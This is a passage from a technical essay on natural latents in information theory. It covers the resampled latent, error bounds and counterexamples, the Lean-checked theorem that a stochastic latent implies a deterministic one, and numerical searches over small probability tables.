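The proof has four steps. First, each observable approximately mediates between the other two. Second, X′ satisfies weak redundancy. Third, Λ therefore accounts for nearly everything X′ reveals about the observables. Fourth, since any one observable is enough to draw Λ, it is also nearly enough to draw X′.

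Ordinary entropy algebra gives a shorter proof with smaller constants. Let d1 = I(X2; X3 | X1), the dependence between X2 and X3 that remains given X1, and define d2 and d3 in the same way. Adding Λ to the comparison gives

d1 ≤ I(X2; Λ | X1) + I(X2; X3 | Λ, X1) ≤ ε_red + ε_med,

and the same bound holds for d2 and d3.

Once X1 is known, the information that X2 and X3 add about X′ is at most the sum of what they add about each of its three parts, because we draw those parts independently given the observables.

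- For X′2, the amount is d1. We draw X′2 using only X1 and X3, and it is related to them just as X2 is.
- For X′3, the amount is also d1, for the same reason.
- For X′1, the amount is at most d1 + d2 + d3. X′1 is a redund over X2 and X3 with errors d2 and d3, and X1 is a mediator between them with error d1. The bound then follows as in the theorem that a mediator determines a redund.

The strong redundancy error for X1 is therefore at most 3d1 + d2 + d3, which is at most 5(ε_med + ε_red). By symmetry, the same bound holds for X2 and X3.

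### The number of observables matters

A simple example shows that the second theorem is false for two observables, a case that Wentworth and Lorell could not prove but thought should be true. Let X2 be a string of 1,000 random bits, and let X1 be a copy of X2 99% of the time and entirely blank otherwise. X1 is itself an excellent latent. It mediates exactly, and its only error is the 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether X1 is blank once X2 is known.

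X′ has a strong redundancy error of about 9.9 bits, more than a hundred times the error of X1. We draw X′1 using only X2, so it contains the string 99% of the time, even when X1 is blank. When X1 is blank but X′1 contains the string, X′ reveals 1,000 bits that can't be learned from X1. A longer string would increase the error of X′ without changing that of X1, so no bound that depends only on the errors of the best latent can hold for two observables. This error is still only about 1% of the information in the string, so X′ remains a reasonable latent in relative terms.

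A third observable that also contained the string would rule out this situation, because X1 would then have to mediate between the other two. It can't do that when it is blank, so no latent would have small errors. But if the third observable is a constant, the example still works under weak redundancy, because leaving out a constant loses no information. The same kind of bound therefore fails for weak redundancy with any number of observables, a case Wentworth had left open.

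*Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* later stated that redrawing a latent from one observable increases its redundancy errors by at most a constant factor, but readers found a mistake in the proof and counterexamples to the result. The blank string in the two-observable example is another counterexample, once we give every combination a tiny positive probability as the theorem requires. The faulty step replaced KL divergence with a squared geometric distance, which is accurate only when the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities is close to 1. The 2024 proofs do not use that step.

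They do use the diagram rules in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, one of which also turned out to be wrong. That rule allowed variables in a fully connected group to be reordered freely, which is not valid in general if arrows enter the group from outside. The third step of the 2024 proof reverses an arrow, but apparently within a group that no outside arrow enters, so the rule still holds there. The entropy proof above uses no diagrams, so neither mistake affects the result for three observables.

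The constants 9 and 7 are too small when there are many observables. For example, if 24 fair bits always have an even sum, any 23 of them determine the last, so redrawing changes nothing and X′ is a copy of the data. Knowing one bit leaves 22 bits of X′ undetermined, so the strong redundancy error is 22 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of one bit and no redundancy error, so the formula would incorrectly limit the error of X′ to 9 bits. The entropy proof extends to n observables if we replace the factor 5 with n + 2, and this example shows that some growth with n is unavoidable.

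### The Gaussian check

Wentworth and Lorell tested the construction on one Gaussian system. A hidden variable θ follows a standard normal distribution, and each of 24 observables is a measurement of θ with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.5. They computed X′ from the distribution of the measurements alone and compared its errors with those of θ.

| Error, in bits | Known latent θ | Resampled latent X′ |
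|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 |
| Strong redundancy, for one measurement | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Weak redundancy | 0.0304 | 0.0301 |

We can derive the figures for θ by hand. The precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance. Before any measurement, θ has variance 1 and therefore precision 1. Each measurement has a noise variance of 1/4, so it adds 4 to the precision. The variance of θ is 1/5 after one measurement and 1/97 after all 24. The entropy of a normal variable depends on its variance through ½ log σ², so the information that one measurement lacks is

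½ log (97/5) = 2.139 bits.

After 23 measurements the variance is 1/93, which gives a weak redundancy error of ½ log (97/93) = 0.0304 bits.

A similar calculation reproduces the strong redundancy error of X′ and splits it into two parts. Given one measurement, X′ provides 2.103 bits about the sum of the other 23 and only 0.028 bits about how they differ from one another. Nearly all the information that the 24 numbers in X′ give about the data therefore concerns a single quantity.

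Neither latent is good by the strong standard, though. All 24 measurements together give 3.30 bits about θ, and a single measurement misses about 65% of that. Making the measurements more accurate raises the absolute error slightly, towards ½ log 24 = 2.29 bits, although the error becomes small relative to the total information about θ. Grouping the measurements into three batches of eight works better, reducing the strong redundancy error of θ to 0.78 bits.

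The check therefore shows that X′ can match a known latent closely, but it covers only one Gaussian system at one noise level. It is also a weak test of the first theorem's bound, which allows a mediation error of about 2.13 bits between the chosen measurement and the others when the total is 0.001.

### Ruling out a better latent

From the error of X′, Wentworth and Lorell concluded that no latent for this system can have

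9 ε_med + 7 ε_red < 2.13 bits.

Those constants do not hold in general for 24 observables, so the conclusion needs another argument, which the first step of the entropy proof provides. If Λ has small errors, any one observable must approximately mediate between any two groups of the others, leaving at most ε_med + ε_red of dependence between them. We can measure that dependence without constructing X′.

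Set aside one measurement and split the remaining 23 into groups of 11 and 12. Given the first measurement, the precision of θ is 5. Adding the smaller group raises it to 49, adding the larger raises it to 53, and adding both raises it to 97. The dependence left between the groups is

½ log [(49 × 53) / (5 × 97)] = 1.21 bits.

Every latent for this system must therefore satisfy ε_med + ε_red ≥ 1.21 bits. This confirms Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion with a much stronger bound, since their inequality would still allow a latent whose two errors sum to 0.24 bits. The sum for θ is 2.14 bits, so no latent can have a sum more than about 43% lower.

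The direct test is also easier to apply to other distributions, because it requires only the mutual information between two groups given a third. If the mutual information is large for even one choice of groups, no good strong natural latent exists. A small value for one choice is inconclusive, since another choice might give a larger one. The test also does not produce a latent, whereas X′ is an explicit candidate whose errors we can compute.

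### Practical limits of the construction

To build X′, we need the distribution of each observable given all the others. For the dice and the Gaussian measurements, a simple model provides these distributions. With samples alone, we would have to estimate them first. Even with the full probability table for n binary observables, writing out the rule for X′ takes 2^n × 2^n entries, or about a trillion for 20 observables. If we already have the conditional distributions, generating a single value of X′ takes only n draws. Measuring its errors takes more computation, because they involve entropies over all the observables and their redrawn copies.

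X′ is also hard to interpret. In the dice example, it replaces 1,500 rolls with another 1,500 rolls, though the useful information is an estimate of five numbers. The recipe doesn't identify those numbers or give a shorter description. X′ also contains its own noise, nearly 3,900 bits for 1,500 rolls of an almost fair die, so it badly fails the deterministic form of redundancy even when its stochastic errors are small.

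We can build X′ even when no natural latent exists. A reader of the 2023 post considered 100 numbers up to a million, redrawn until their sum leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by a million. Given the other 99 numbers, each number has only two possible values, one apart. X′ is therefore nearly a copy of the data, and a single number reveals very little about X′. This example does not refute the conjecture that X′ is natural whenever some natural latent exists, but it means that we must always compute the errors.

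Wentworth came to see the construction as a specialised tool. In the comments on the 2024 post, he wrote that he had once thought of this kind of calculation as the main use of the theory. When a reader asked about finding natural latents in the language model Llama, he replied that people would usually propose a candidate by some other method and then test it. He expected resampling to be useful mainly for ruling out better latents, for example when designing a toy environment with known natural latents to train a system in.

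## Is it enough to search among deterministic latents?

A search over all rules P(Λ | X) includes noisy latents such as the resampled X′, which contains thousands of bits of its own noise. Searching only deterministic latents would be simpler, because each one just sorts the possible combinations of values into groups. *Redux: (∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (Lorell, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, for two observables with finitely many values, the best grouping has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic latent. Other contributors have since lowered the factor to below 7. The theorem guarantees that a good grouping exists but doesn't provide a fast way to find it.

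### What a search over groupings would save

For a two-valued latent over a 4×4 table, the rule P(Λ | X) consists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1, which a search can vary continuously. A deterministic latent instead assigns each cell of the table to one group. A 2×2 table has 15 possible groupings, a 3×3 table has 21,147, and a 4×4 table has about 10 billion. Because the number of groupings is finite, a program that tries every grouping of a small table is guaranteed to find the best one.

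A deterministic latent is also easier to use. If H(Λ | X1) is ε bits, someone who sees only X1 and guesses the most likely value of Λ is wrong at most ε/2 of the time. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* left open whether low conditional entropy means that some function of X1 equals the latent with high probability, and this standard inequality shows that it does. Stochastic latents have no such guarantee, and Wentworth and Lorell recalled that using them had put an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything in an early paper.

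In the exact case, it is enough to search among deterministic latents, because any exact natural latent is the component label plus irrelevant noise, and dropping the noise leaves a deterministic latent.

In the approximate case, signal and noise can't be cleanly separated, as with the digits of a die's bias. For a smaller example, let X1 and X2 be fair bits that disagree with probability q, and let h(q) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. A constant has a total error of 1 − h(q), a copy of X1 has h(q), and no other grouping beats both. The best grouping therefore switches abruptly from the copy to the constant as q passes 11%, although the distribution changes smoothly. A general recipe for turning stochastic latents into groupings would have to make such switches at roughly the right points. One person who worked on the problem tried several recipes on this kind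 of example and found none that did.

### The proof of August 2025

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that if a stochastic latent over two observables has all three errors at most ε, then there is a deterministic latent with errors of at most roughly 2ε or 3ε. The bound had to hold for large errors as well as small ones. Four months later, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they announced their own three-step proof, with a factor of nine.

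1. Replace Λ with Λ′, a new draw from P(Λ | X1). Once X1 is known, X2 adds nothing about Λ′, so one redundancy error is zero. The theorem in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* was supposed to keep the other two errors small.
2. Move from Λ′ to a Pareto-optimal latent that is at least as good on all three errors. Pareto-optimal means that no error can fall without another rising.
3. Merge any values of this latent that can occur with the same value of X1. After the merging, X1 determines the latent.

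Merging is harmless if the merged values make the same predictions about X2, and the proof derived this from the optimality in step 2. It took a weighted sum of the errors and differentiated it with respect to P(Λ | X). At an optimum, if two latent values λ and λ′ can both occur with the same x1, the ratio P(x2 | λ) / P(x2 | λ′) cannot depend on x2. Both distributions sum to 1, so the ratio must be 1 and the distributions identical.

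A reader illustrated the idea with a mirror and a person's skin, where the temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether the skin has goose pimples. If both happen at about the same temperatures, the temperature is a stochastic natural latent, but neither observation reveals its exact value. Wentworth expected the merged latent to have two values, one for temperatures at which the mirror fogs and one for the rest.

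### Why redrawing the latent fails

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who later wrote *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, found the mistake in the resampling theorem behind step 1. The proof replaced KL divergence with a squared distance between the square roots of the probabilities, and relied on scaling all the errors down towards zero to make this accurate. The approximation requires the ratio of an event's two probabilities to approach 1, but the scaling shrank both probabilities together, so the ratio never did. If one distribution gives an event a tiny probability z and the other gives it z divided by a million, the KL divergence is about 6.4 times the approximation, however small z is. A more extreme ratio makes the discrepancy larger.

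Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample to the theorem itself, in which redrawing the latent produced an error more than ten times the larger of the two original redundancy errors. They used exact symbolic arithmetic because floating-point calculations sometimes gave wrong answers at such small probabilities. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar violations in their own experiments and dismissed them as numerical error. After checking the code, they found that increasing one parameter of the counterexample made the ratio as large as they liked, so the theorem would fail with any constant.

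The theorem used only the two redundancy conditions, so one might hope that adding the mediation condition would rescue step 1. We can rule this out with Wentworth's channel example. There, Alice gives a channel carrying N = 1,000,000 bits a probability δ = 2⁻⁵⁰ of being broken. The matching latent, which equals the input unless the two ends differ and is then blank, has a total error of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits. Compare it with any latent that we draw using X1 alone, whose total error is

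I(X1; X2) + I(Λ; X1) − 2 I(Λ; X2).

X2 carries information about Λ only when the channel works, so I(Λ; X2) is at most (1 − δ) I(Λ; X1). Since I(Λ; X1) cannot exceed N, the total error is at least about δN, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits. This is ten thousand times the error of the matching latent, and the factor grows without limit as the string gets longer. The same holds for latents drawn using X2 alone. The latent that Step 1 requires therefore does not always exist.

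### What survived of the resampling theorem

Wentworth and Lorell soon proved a weaker result about imposing both redundancy conditions in turn. Let P be the true joint distribution of the observables and the latent. Let Q be the distribution we get by redrawing the latent from X1, and S the one we get by redrawing it from X2. To impose both conditions, start from Q and redraw the latent from X2, using Q's own conditional distribution. Call the result R. Then

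D(P ‖ R) ≤ D(P ‖ Q) + D(P ‖ S).

The terms on the right are the two stochastic redundancy errors of the original latent, so the errors simply add. The proof takes two lines. In both S and R, the latent depends on the observables only through X2, which gives

D(P ‖ R) = D(P ‖ S) + D(S ‖ R).

The last term compares P with Q only on X2 and the latent. Ignoring X1 can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so D(S ‖ R) is at most D(P ‖ Q).

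This result does not repair step 1, because it bounds D(P ‖ R), while the remaining redundancy error of the redrawn latent is D(Q ‖ R). For the matching latent in the channel example, D(P ‖ R) is at most 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits, while D(Q ‖ R) is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference comes from the rare cases in which the channel is broken. The latent is then blank under P, but under Q it almost always contains the input string, which X2 does not reveal.

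*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* recovers the original theorem by changing the measure of error to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence from each of two distributions to their equal mixture. This divergence never exceeds one bit, so an event with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ contributes only about 2⁻⁵⁰ bits, even if it involves a million-bit string. The same ceiling is a drawback for mediation, because a constant latent that leaves nearly a million bits of dependence between the ends of Alice's channel would have an error of less than one bit. The post leaves open whether the rest of the theory should switch to the new measure.

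Gillen and Harwood also tried to bound the best deterministic error directly. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood noted that any function of the two observables has redundancy errors of at most H(X2 | X1) and H(X1 | X2), because someone who knows one observable needs at most the value of the other to compute the function. *Small Steps* explains that a proof also needs a lower bound on stochastic error, to show that noisy latents could not have done much better. In their numerical searches on binary observables, the largest ratio of deterministic to stochastic error was about 1.82, which suggested that the conjecture was true even though the proof had failed.

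### Could the 2025 steps still serve as a search method?

Wentworth acknowledged in the comments that step 2 is non-constructive, because it asserts that a suitable Pareto-optimal latent exists without showing how to reach it. He suggested a straightforward procedure instead. In the mirror example, it draws a new temperature T′ given the state of the mirror, keeps adjusting the latent in a fixed direction that improves the errors until no improvement remains, and then merges equivalent values.

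This procedure can get stuck at a noisy latent. An example is when X1 and X2 are fair bits that disagree 10% of the time, and Λ′ is a copy of X1 that is wrong 10% of the time.

| Latent | Mediation error | Missing after X1 alone | Missing after X2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Λ′, a noisy copy of X1 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| A constant | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |

Mrs. Gerber's Lemma, a 1973 inequality by Aaron Wyner and Jacob Ziv, implies that Λ′ is already Pareto-optimal. No latent that also has zero error after X1 improves on one of its other two errors without worsening the other. Yet the two values of Λ′ can't merge, because one gives X2 = 1 a probability of 18% and the other gives it 82%. The proof's derivative argument doesn't cover this case because it needs a positive weight on at least one of the other two errors. At Λ′, all the weight has to go on the error that is zero, and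 the derivative condition then imposes no constraint.

If we minimise a weighted sum of all three errors, with fixed positive weights, the search can move away from Λ′, but the resulting latent may not have the zero error that the merging step relies on. Wentworth reported that when he and Lorell optimised latents numerically without the resampling step, they often got latents that lacked the structure needed for merging. The procedure may still be a useful heuristic if one computes the errors of the latent it returns.

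### The theorem of August 2026

Lorell returned to the conjecture by spending about a month using language models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every inference. The resulting theorem covers any joint distribution of two observables with finitely many values. It states that some function Γ of the two observables satisfies

I(X1; X2 | Γ) + H(Γ | X1) + H(Γ | X2) ≤ C × [I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(Λ; X2 | X1) + I(Λ; X1 | X2)]

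for every latent Λ, with C = 1,771. Unlike the 2025 proof, it does not assume that every combination of values has positive probability.

Lorell did not write the argument out in prose and had not studied its details carefully. A reader objected that a language model can prove something subtly different from what its user intended, for example by adding a convenient assumption. Lean would not detect this, since it checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written. Another commenter gave the best answer to this objection. Before Lorell's post appeared, they had written their own formal version of the conjecture without AI. They connected Lorell's proof to that version and ran the result through a stricter checking tool, which would probably have exposed an error in Lorell's wording of the theorem.

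Contributors soon reported improvements in the comments, with links to their code.

| Case | What contributors reported | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Two finite observables | C lowered to 698, 517, 96 and then below 7 | Lean |
| Two binary observables | C = 2 is enough | Lean |
| Two finite observables | C must be greater than 2 | Exact computer arithmetic, not Lean |
| Any finite number of observables | A bound that depends on the number of observables, for strong and weak redundancy | Lean |

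The lower limit comes from an explicit distribution built on a circle of 30 points. It rules out Lorell's estimate of about 1.84 for the constant, which was based on numerical tests. For two observables, the constant therefore lies between 2 and 7.

The size of the factor matters in practice. For Carol's coin, the bias has a total stochastic error of 1 bit, so a factor of 7 guarantees a grouping with a total error of at most 7 bits. A constant latent has an error of only 3.9 bits. That error grows with the information the batches share, by half a bit each time the batches double in length, so the guaranteed error is lower than the constant's only for batches of more than about 75,000 flips. With the original factor of 1,771, the required number of flips would have over a thousand digits. Actual groupings can do much better than the guarantee. For batches of 1,000 flips, dividing the share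 of heads into eight bands gives a total error of about 1.6 bits.

### What the theorem offers a search

For a finite table, the theorem guarantees that an exhaustive search over groupings of the cells will find one whose total error is less than 7 times that of the best stochastic latent. So if no grouping has a small error, no stochastic latent does either. Lorell has said he would like a constructive proof, which might lead to a faster method.

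Searching only the groupings of the values of X1 does not work as a general method, although it would reduce the candidates for a 4×4 table from 10 billion to 15. Such a grouping is a latent that depends on X1 alone, and the channel example shows that the error of such a latent can exceed that of the best grouping of cells by any factor.

A stochastic latent found by another method can still narrow the search. If its total error is s, the best grouping Γ has a total error of at most 7s. Since any mediator approximately determines any redund, the stochastic latent then leaves at most 8s bits of uncertainty about Γ. Much of the remaining work is deciding which distinctions in the stochastic latent to keep.

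The theorem limits the total error but not how it divides between mediation and redundancy. One contributor had hoped for a stronger version, in which the grouping has no more mediation error than the stochastic latent and only the redundancy errors may grow by a constant factor. Another reader posted a counterexample written by the model Claude Opus 5, which we can check by hand. It uses the two bits that disagree 10% of the time and a latent that reveals X1 with probability 1% and is otherwise blank. This latent's mediation error is 1% below that of a constant, and its redundancy errors sum to 0.0047 bits. A constant grouping therefore has too much mediation error, and every non-constant grouping of these cells has redundancy errors of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times as much. The ratio grows without limit as the latent reveals X1 less often.

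The stochastic latent has an advantage here because it can mix two groupings at random, in any proportion, while a deterministic latent must choose one. A search with a strict limit on mediation error therefore cannot rely on deterministic latents alone. Weighting the errors is safer than setting a strict limit, because if mediation counts w times as much as redundancy, Lorell's theorem still applies with C multiplied by the larger of w and 1/w. No one has yet proved whether a single constant works for all weights.

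## What have numerical searches on small distributions found?

On the smallest tables, the best grouping has a total error at most about 1.82 times that of the best known stochastic latent. Gillen and Harwood reported this in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, seven months before Lorell's proof. They searched for counterexamples while trying to prove that a good stochastic latent implies a good deterministic one.

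### Two fair bits

In the simplest experiment, X1, X2 and Λ each take two values. The joint distribution of X1 and X2 is a table of four probabilities, and four more probabilities define the latent by giving the chance that Λ = 0 in each cell. The program keeps the table fixed and adjusts the latent to minimise the sum of the mediation error and the two redundancy errors.

Mathematica could not solve this problem exactly for a general table, so Gillen and Harwood fixed both marginals at one half. The table then depends only on q, the probability that the two bits disagree. They varied q across its range and plotted the lowest stochastic and deterministic errors at each value.

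Any search on these tables has to beat three baselines: a constant, with a total error of 1 − h(q), and a copy of X1 and a copy of X2, each with a total error of h(q). The best grouping is always one of these three.

The best noisy latent the optimiser finds is pure noise, which is equivalent to a constant, when the bits disagree at least 25% of the time. Below 25%, Λ is a fair coin flip whenever the bits disagree. When they agree, Λ matches them with some probability a, which increases towards 1 as disagreements become rarer.

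With this pattern, the total error is

4 h(m) − h(q) − 3(1 − q) h(a) − 3q, where m = (1 − q)a + q/2

is the probability that Λ matches X1. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

[m / (1 − m)]⁴ = [a / (1 − a)]³.

One solution is always a = ½, the pure-noise latent. Dividing out this root leaves a degree-six polynomial, the same degree Gillen and Harwood report for their solution. Solving the equation gives the following errors, in bits.

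| Bits disagree | Constant | Copy of X1 | Best noisy latent | Best grouping ÷ noisy latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| 15% | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 1.39 |
| 11% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.275 | 1.82 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 1.44 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.21 |

Gillen and Harwood put the peak ratio at 1.81792. It occurs where the constant and the copies tie, with an error of half a bit each. The best noisy latent at that point is a mixture of these three baselines. About 90% of the time it copies one of the two bits, chosen at random, and otherwise it flips a coin. If Λ also recorded which of these had happened, its total error would be the average of the baselines' errors, which is still half a bit. Leaving out that record lowers the total error by 0.225 bits.

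Gillen and Harwood hoped to turn this idea into a general proof, since noisy latents can often be written as mixtures of deterministic ones. By convexity, a mixture's redundancy errors are at most the average of its components' errors, but a proof requires a limit on how much mixing can reduce these errors. They tried inequalities that give such a limit, but the resulting factor could become arbitrarily large.

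### Which part of the 2×2 result is exact?

Gillen and Harwood found the pattern by inspecting the optimiser's output. Once they assumed it, they could solve for the remaining parameter exactly. They also calculated that any small change to the latent's four numbers increases the total error, so the latent is a local minimum. They believed it was also the global minimum but did not rule out the alternatives, so they described the result as almost a proof. They located the peak numerically, using the exact error curves.

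A standard inequality closes the gap for half of the range. For any latent over two observables, the total stochastic error equals

I(X1; X2) + 3 I(Λ; X1, X2) − 2 I(Λ; X1) − 2 I(Λ; X2).

The Bonami–Beckner inequality, a result about noisy bits, implies that if two fair bits disagree between 25% and 50% of the time, I(Λ; X1) + I(Λ; X2) is at most 1.5 times I(Λ; X1, X2). The last three terms of the formula then add up to at least zero, so no latent in this range does better than a constant, even a latent with more than two values.

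Below 25%, a better noisy latent might still exist, which would make the true ratio higher than the one in the table. The later Lean proof for binary observables limits the ratio to 2, so the largest ratio for any 2×2 table lies between 1.82 and 2.

Gillen and Harwood also tried tables with unequal marginals. The curves changed, but the largest ratio did not appear to increase. With strongly unequal marginals, the best grouping could have a somewhat lower error than all three baselines.

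### The search over 3×3 tables

For 3×3 tables, Gillen and Harwood used two nested searches. The outer search looked for distributions with a large ratio of deterministic to stochastic error, using Bayesian optimisation, a method that chooses what to try next based on the results so far. For each distribution, the inner search looked for the best latent of each kind. After tens of hours of searching, the largest ratios clustered around 1.79. A few runs gave higher values, but these came from poor solutions in the inner search.

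The search over 3×3 tables levelled off near a ratio of 1.79, which is below the true maximum. Any 2×2 table becomes a 3×3 table if we give each observable a third value with probability zero, so some 3×3 tables have a ratio of at least 1.818.

Failures of the inner search can distort the ratio in either direction. If the program overestimates the lowest deterministic error, the ratio is too high and the distribution looks like a new record, which researchers tend to notice and check. If the program overestimates the lowest stochastic error, the ratio is too low and a real record looks ordinary, so nobody has a reason to examine it again. For a 3×3 table, trying all 21,147 groupings would eliminate the first kind of failure, but no comparable list exists for stochastic latents.

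### Why searches get stuck

Gillen and Harwood reported many local optima, meaning latents that no small change improves even though better ones exist. The problem became much worse as the tables grew, partly because the number of parameters increases quickly. A two-valued latent over a 2×2 table has four parameters, a three-valued latent over a 3×3 table has 18, and a four-valued latent over a 4×4 table has 48.

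The number of local optima can grow quickly with the number of blocks in a table. Suppose a table consists of four equally likely blocks, with X1 and X2 independent within each block, and the search uses a latent with two values. Any division of the blocks into two groups gives a latent with no redundancy error. If the latent is changed slightly in any cell, neither X1 nor X2 fully determines it, and for a small enough change the added redundancy error is larger than any reduction in the mediation error. Each of the seven possible divisions is therefore a local optimum. Three of them put two blocks in each group and have a total error of 1 bit. The other four separate one block from the rest and have a total error of 1.19 bits, and a search that reaches one of these can't improve on it in small steps. With 20 blocks, there are 524,287 possible divisions.

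Allowing more latent values removes this trap but adds parameters. The usual remedy is to repeat the search from many random starting points and keep the best result. This becomes less reliable as the number of poor local optima increases.

Starting from pure noise causes a different difficulty, because small changes there have no first-order effect on the error. From the formula for the total error, the second-order effect of a small change can reduce the error only if the table's second singular value is above one half. For two fair bits, this means that they disagree less than 25% of the time, the same threshold at which the optimiser stopped returning pure noise.

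### When the arithmetic hides a counterexample

A numerical search can also support a false theorem. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* included a plot of the worst cases a numerical optimiser could find for its theorem. These cases appeared to stay within the theorem's bound, but Gillen and Harwood later found violations of it.

The violations occur when nearly all the probability falls on one outcome. One of the stronger examples uses probabilities of 10⁻⁹⁰ and 10⁻⁹¹. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so an entropy of around one bit has a rounding error of around 10⁻¹⁶ bits. If the program calculates a redundancy error by subtracting two such entropies, and the true difference is near 10⁻⁹⁰, the result is only rounding noise.

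When the violations first appeared, one of the pair assumed they were a bug and spent a full day looking for it. They then switched to SymPy, a Python library that can calculate to any chosen precision, but it sometimes lost precision without warning, and they eventually moved to Mathematica. More precise arithmetic lets a program evaluate extreme distributions correctly, but the search still has to reach them, and a program that samples tables evenly will almost never try a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰.

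*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* describes tests of its revised bounds on three binary variables, using random sampling and simple gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves in the direction that increases the error fastest. The post also proves the bounds, so these tests matter less to its argument.

### Comparing records

A reported ratio also depends on how one combines the errors. Lorell got about 3.4 when he tried to reproduce a counterexample with a reported ratio of 9.77. He had divided by the sum of the original latent's three errors (one mediation and two redundancy), while Gillen and Harwood had divided by the largest of them.

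An earlier experiment illustrates the same issue. While the $500 bounty was open, a contributor built two observables by copying a hidden fair bit. Each copy was wrong 10% of the time, and the two tended to be wrong together. The contributor used the hidden bit as the stochastic latent and compared the largest of its three errors with the largest error of each of several deterministic latents. For every deterministic latent on the initial list, including a constant and a copy, the largest error was more than five times that of the hidden bit.

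The observables in this experiment are again two fair bits that disagree 10.08% of the time. The hidden bit is close to the best noisy latent for their joint distribution. The best grouping's total error is only 1.74 times worse than the hidden bit's.

The initial list also omitted a useful grouping that separates the case where both bits are 1 from all other cases. This grouping leaves about 0.24 bits of uncertainty given either observable, whereas a copy leaves 0.47 bits given one observable and none given the other. Adding it lowered the ratio of largest errors to roughly 2.5. The contributor then used hill climbing, which makes small random changes and keeps those that help, and reported other distributions with ratios above 5 even with this grouping on the list. These ratios are compatible with the 1.82 figure because the largest single error can grow by a factor of up to six even if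 the total error at most doubles.

### From small tables to large ones

A counterexample in a small table disproves a general claim, because the same table also appears inside larger ones. While trying to repair the resampling theorem, Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that forcing a distribution to satisfy several independence conditions in turn produces a divergence of at most a constant times the sum of the separate errors. Lorell disproved the most general version numerically. The tests found no counterexample to the version for the two redundancy conditions, which was later proved.

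Failing to find a counterexample is much weaker evidence than finding one. Gillen and Harwood considered their results moderately strong evidence that a constant factor exists for all finite tables, and Lorell's theorem proved that it does. Their estimate of the factor was less reliable, since the circle of 30 points found in 2026 has a ratio above 2. Nothing in the results for tables with two or three values per observable suggested this.

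Small tables also lack the kind of structure that makes natural latents useful. For example, the strings of 2k bits that match only in their first half have an exact natural latent, but all three baselines have an error of k bits. Even with k = 1, each observable has four possible values, so the example needs a 4×4 table. A 2×2 table can't contain a similar example, because its only non-constant exact natural latent is a copy of an observable.

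A 3×3 table gives a smaller example. Half of the probability is spread evenly over a 2×2 block, and the other half is on the single cell where both observables take their third value. The block label has no error, while a copy of one observable has an error of half a bit and a constant has an error of one bit. Testing only the baselines can therefore miss the best latent, even though it worked for every table with two fair bits.

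Table size also limits how much information the observables can share. The maximum is one bit in a 2×2 table and 1.58 bits in a 3×3 table. Carol's two batches of coin flips share 3.9 bits. A two-valued latent over their table of head counts has about a million adjustable numbers, compared with four in the first experiment.

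## What should a search optimise, and which existing algorithms come close?

The searches on small tables computed three errors for every candidate and minimised their sum. In *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, Daniel C proposed a simpler target, which is to fix the latent's entropy and maximise the sum of its mutual information with each observable. For deterministic latents, this is equivalent to minimising the errors. The same algebra shows how close several older algorithms, designed for other purposes, come to searching for natural latents.

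### One sum in place of several errors

Write k for the entropy H(Λ) and S for the sum I(X1; Λ) + ... + I(Xn; Λ). Let TC(X) be the total correlation of the observables, and TC(X | Λ) the total correlation that remains once Λ is known, which is the mediation error. Expanding each term of S gives

S = TC(X) − TC(X | Λ) + I(X; Λ).

If Λ is deterministic, the observables fix its value, so I(X; Λ) = k and

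S = TC(X) + k − TC(X | Λ).

Each redundancy error is H(Λ | Xi) = k − I(Xi; Λ), so the redundancy errors add up to nk − S, or

(n − 1)k − TC(X) + TC(X | Λ).

The data determine TC(X), so once k is fixed, only TC(X | Λ) can vary. Lowering the mediation error by one bit then raises S and lowers the summed redundancy errors by one bit each. The two conditions therefore conflict only when k changes. The identity constrains only the sum of the redundancy errors, not how they divide among the observables. If Λ is a copy of X1, for example, all of the redundancy error falls on the other observables.

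Without a limit on k, the sum is useless, because a copy of all the data maximises it. Instead of fixing k, a search can charge a price p for each bit of entropy and maximise S − pk. Adding the mediation error to the n redundancy errors gives

total error = TC(X) + (n + 1)k − 2S,

so minimising the total error means charging a price of (n + 1)/2. Giving mediation more weight moves the price towards 1, and giving redundancy more weight moves it towards n. A bit of information that m observables fully reveal adds m to the sum and costs p, so it is worth including only if m exceeds p. When all the errors count equally, more than half of the observables must reveal it.

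The table applies three prices to four deterministic latents for Carol's coin, which has n = 2. All values are in bits.

| Candidate latent | k | S | S − k | S − 1.5k | S − 2k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median of batch 1 | 1 | 1.94 | 0.94 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| Share of heads in batch 1, in eight equal bands | 3 | 5.65 | 2.65 | 1.15 | −0.35 |
| Exact number of heads in batch 1 | 9.97 | 13.85 | 3.88 | −1.10 | −6.09 |

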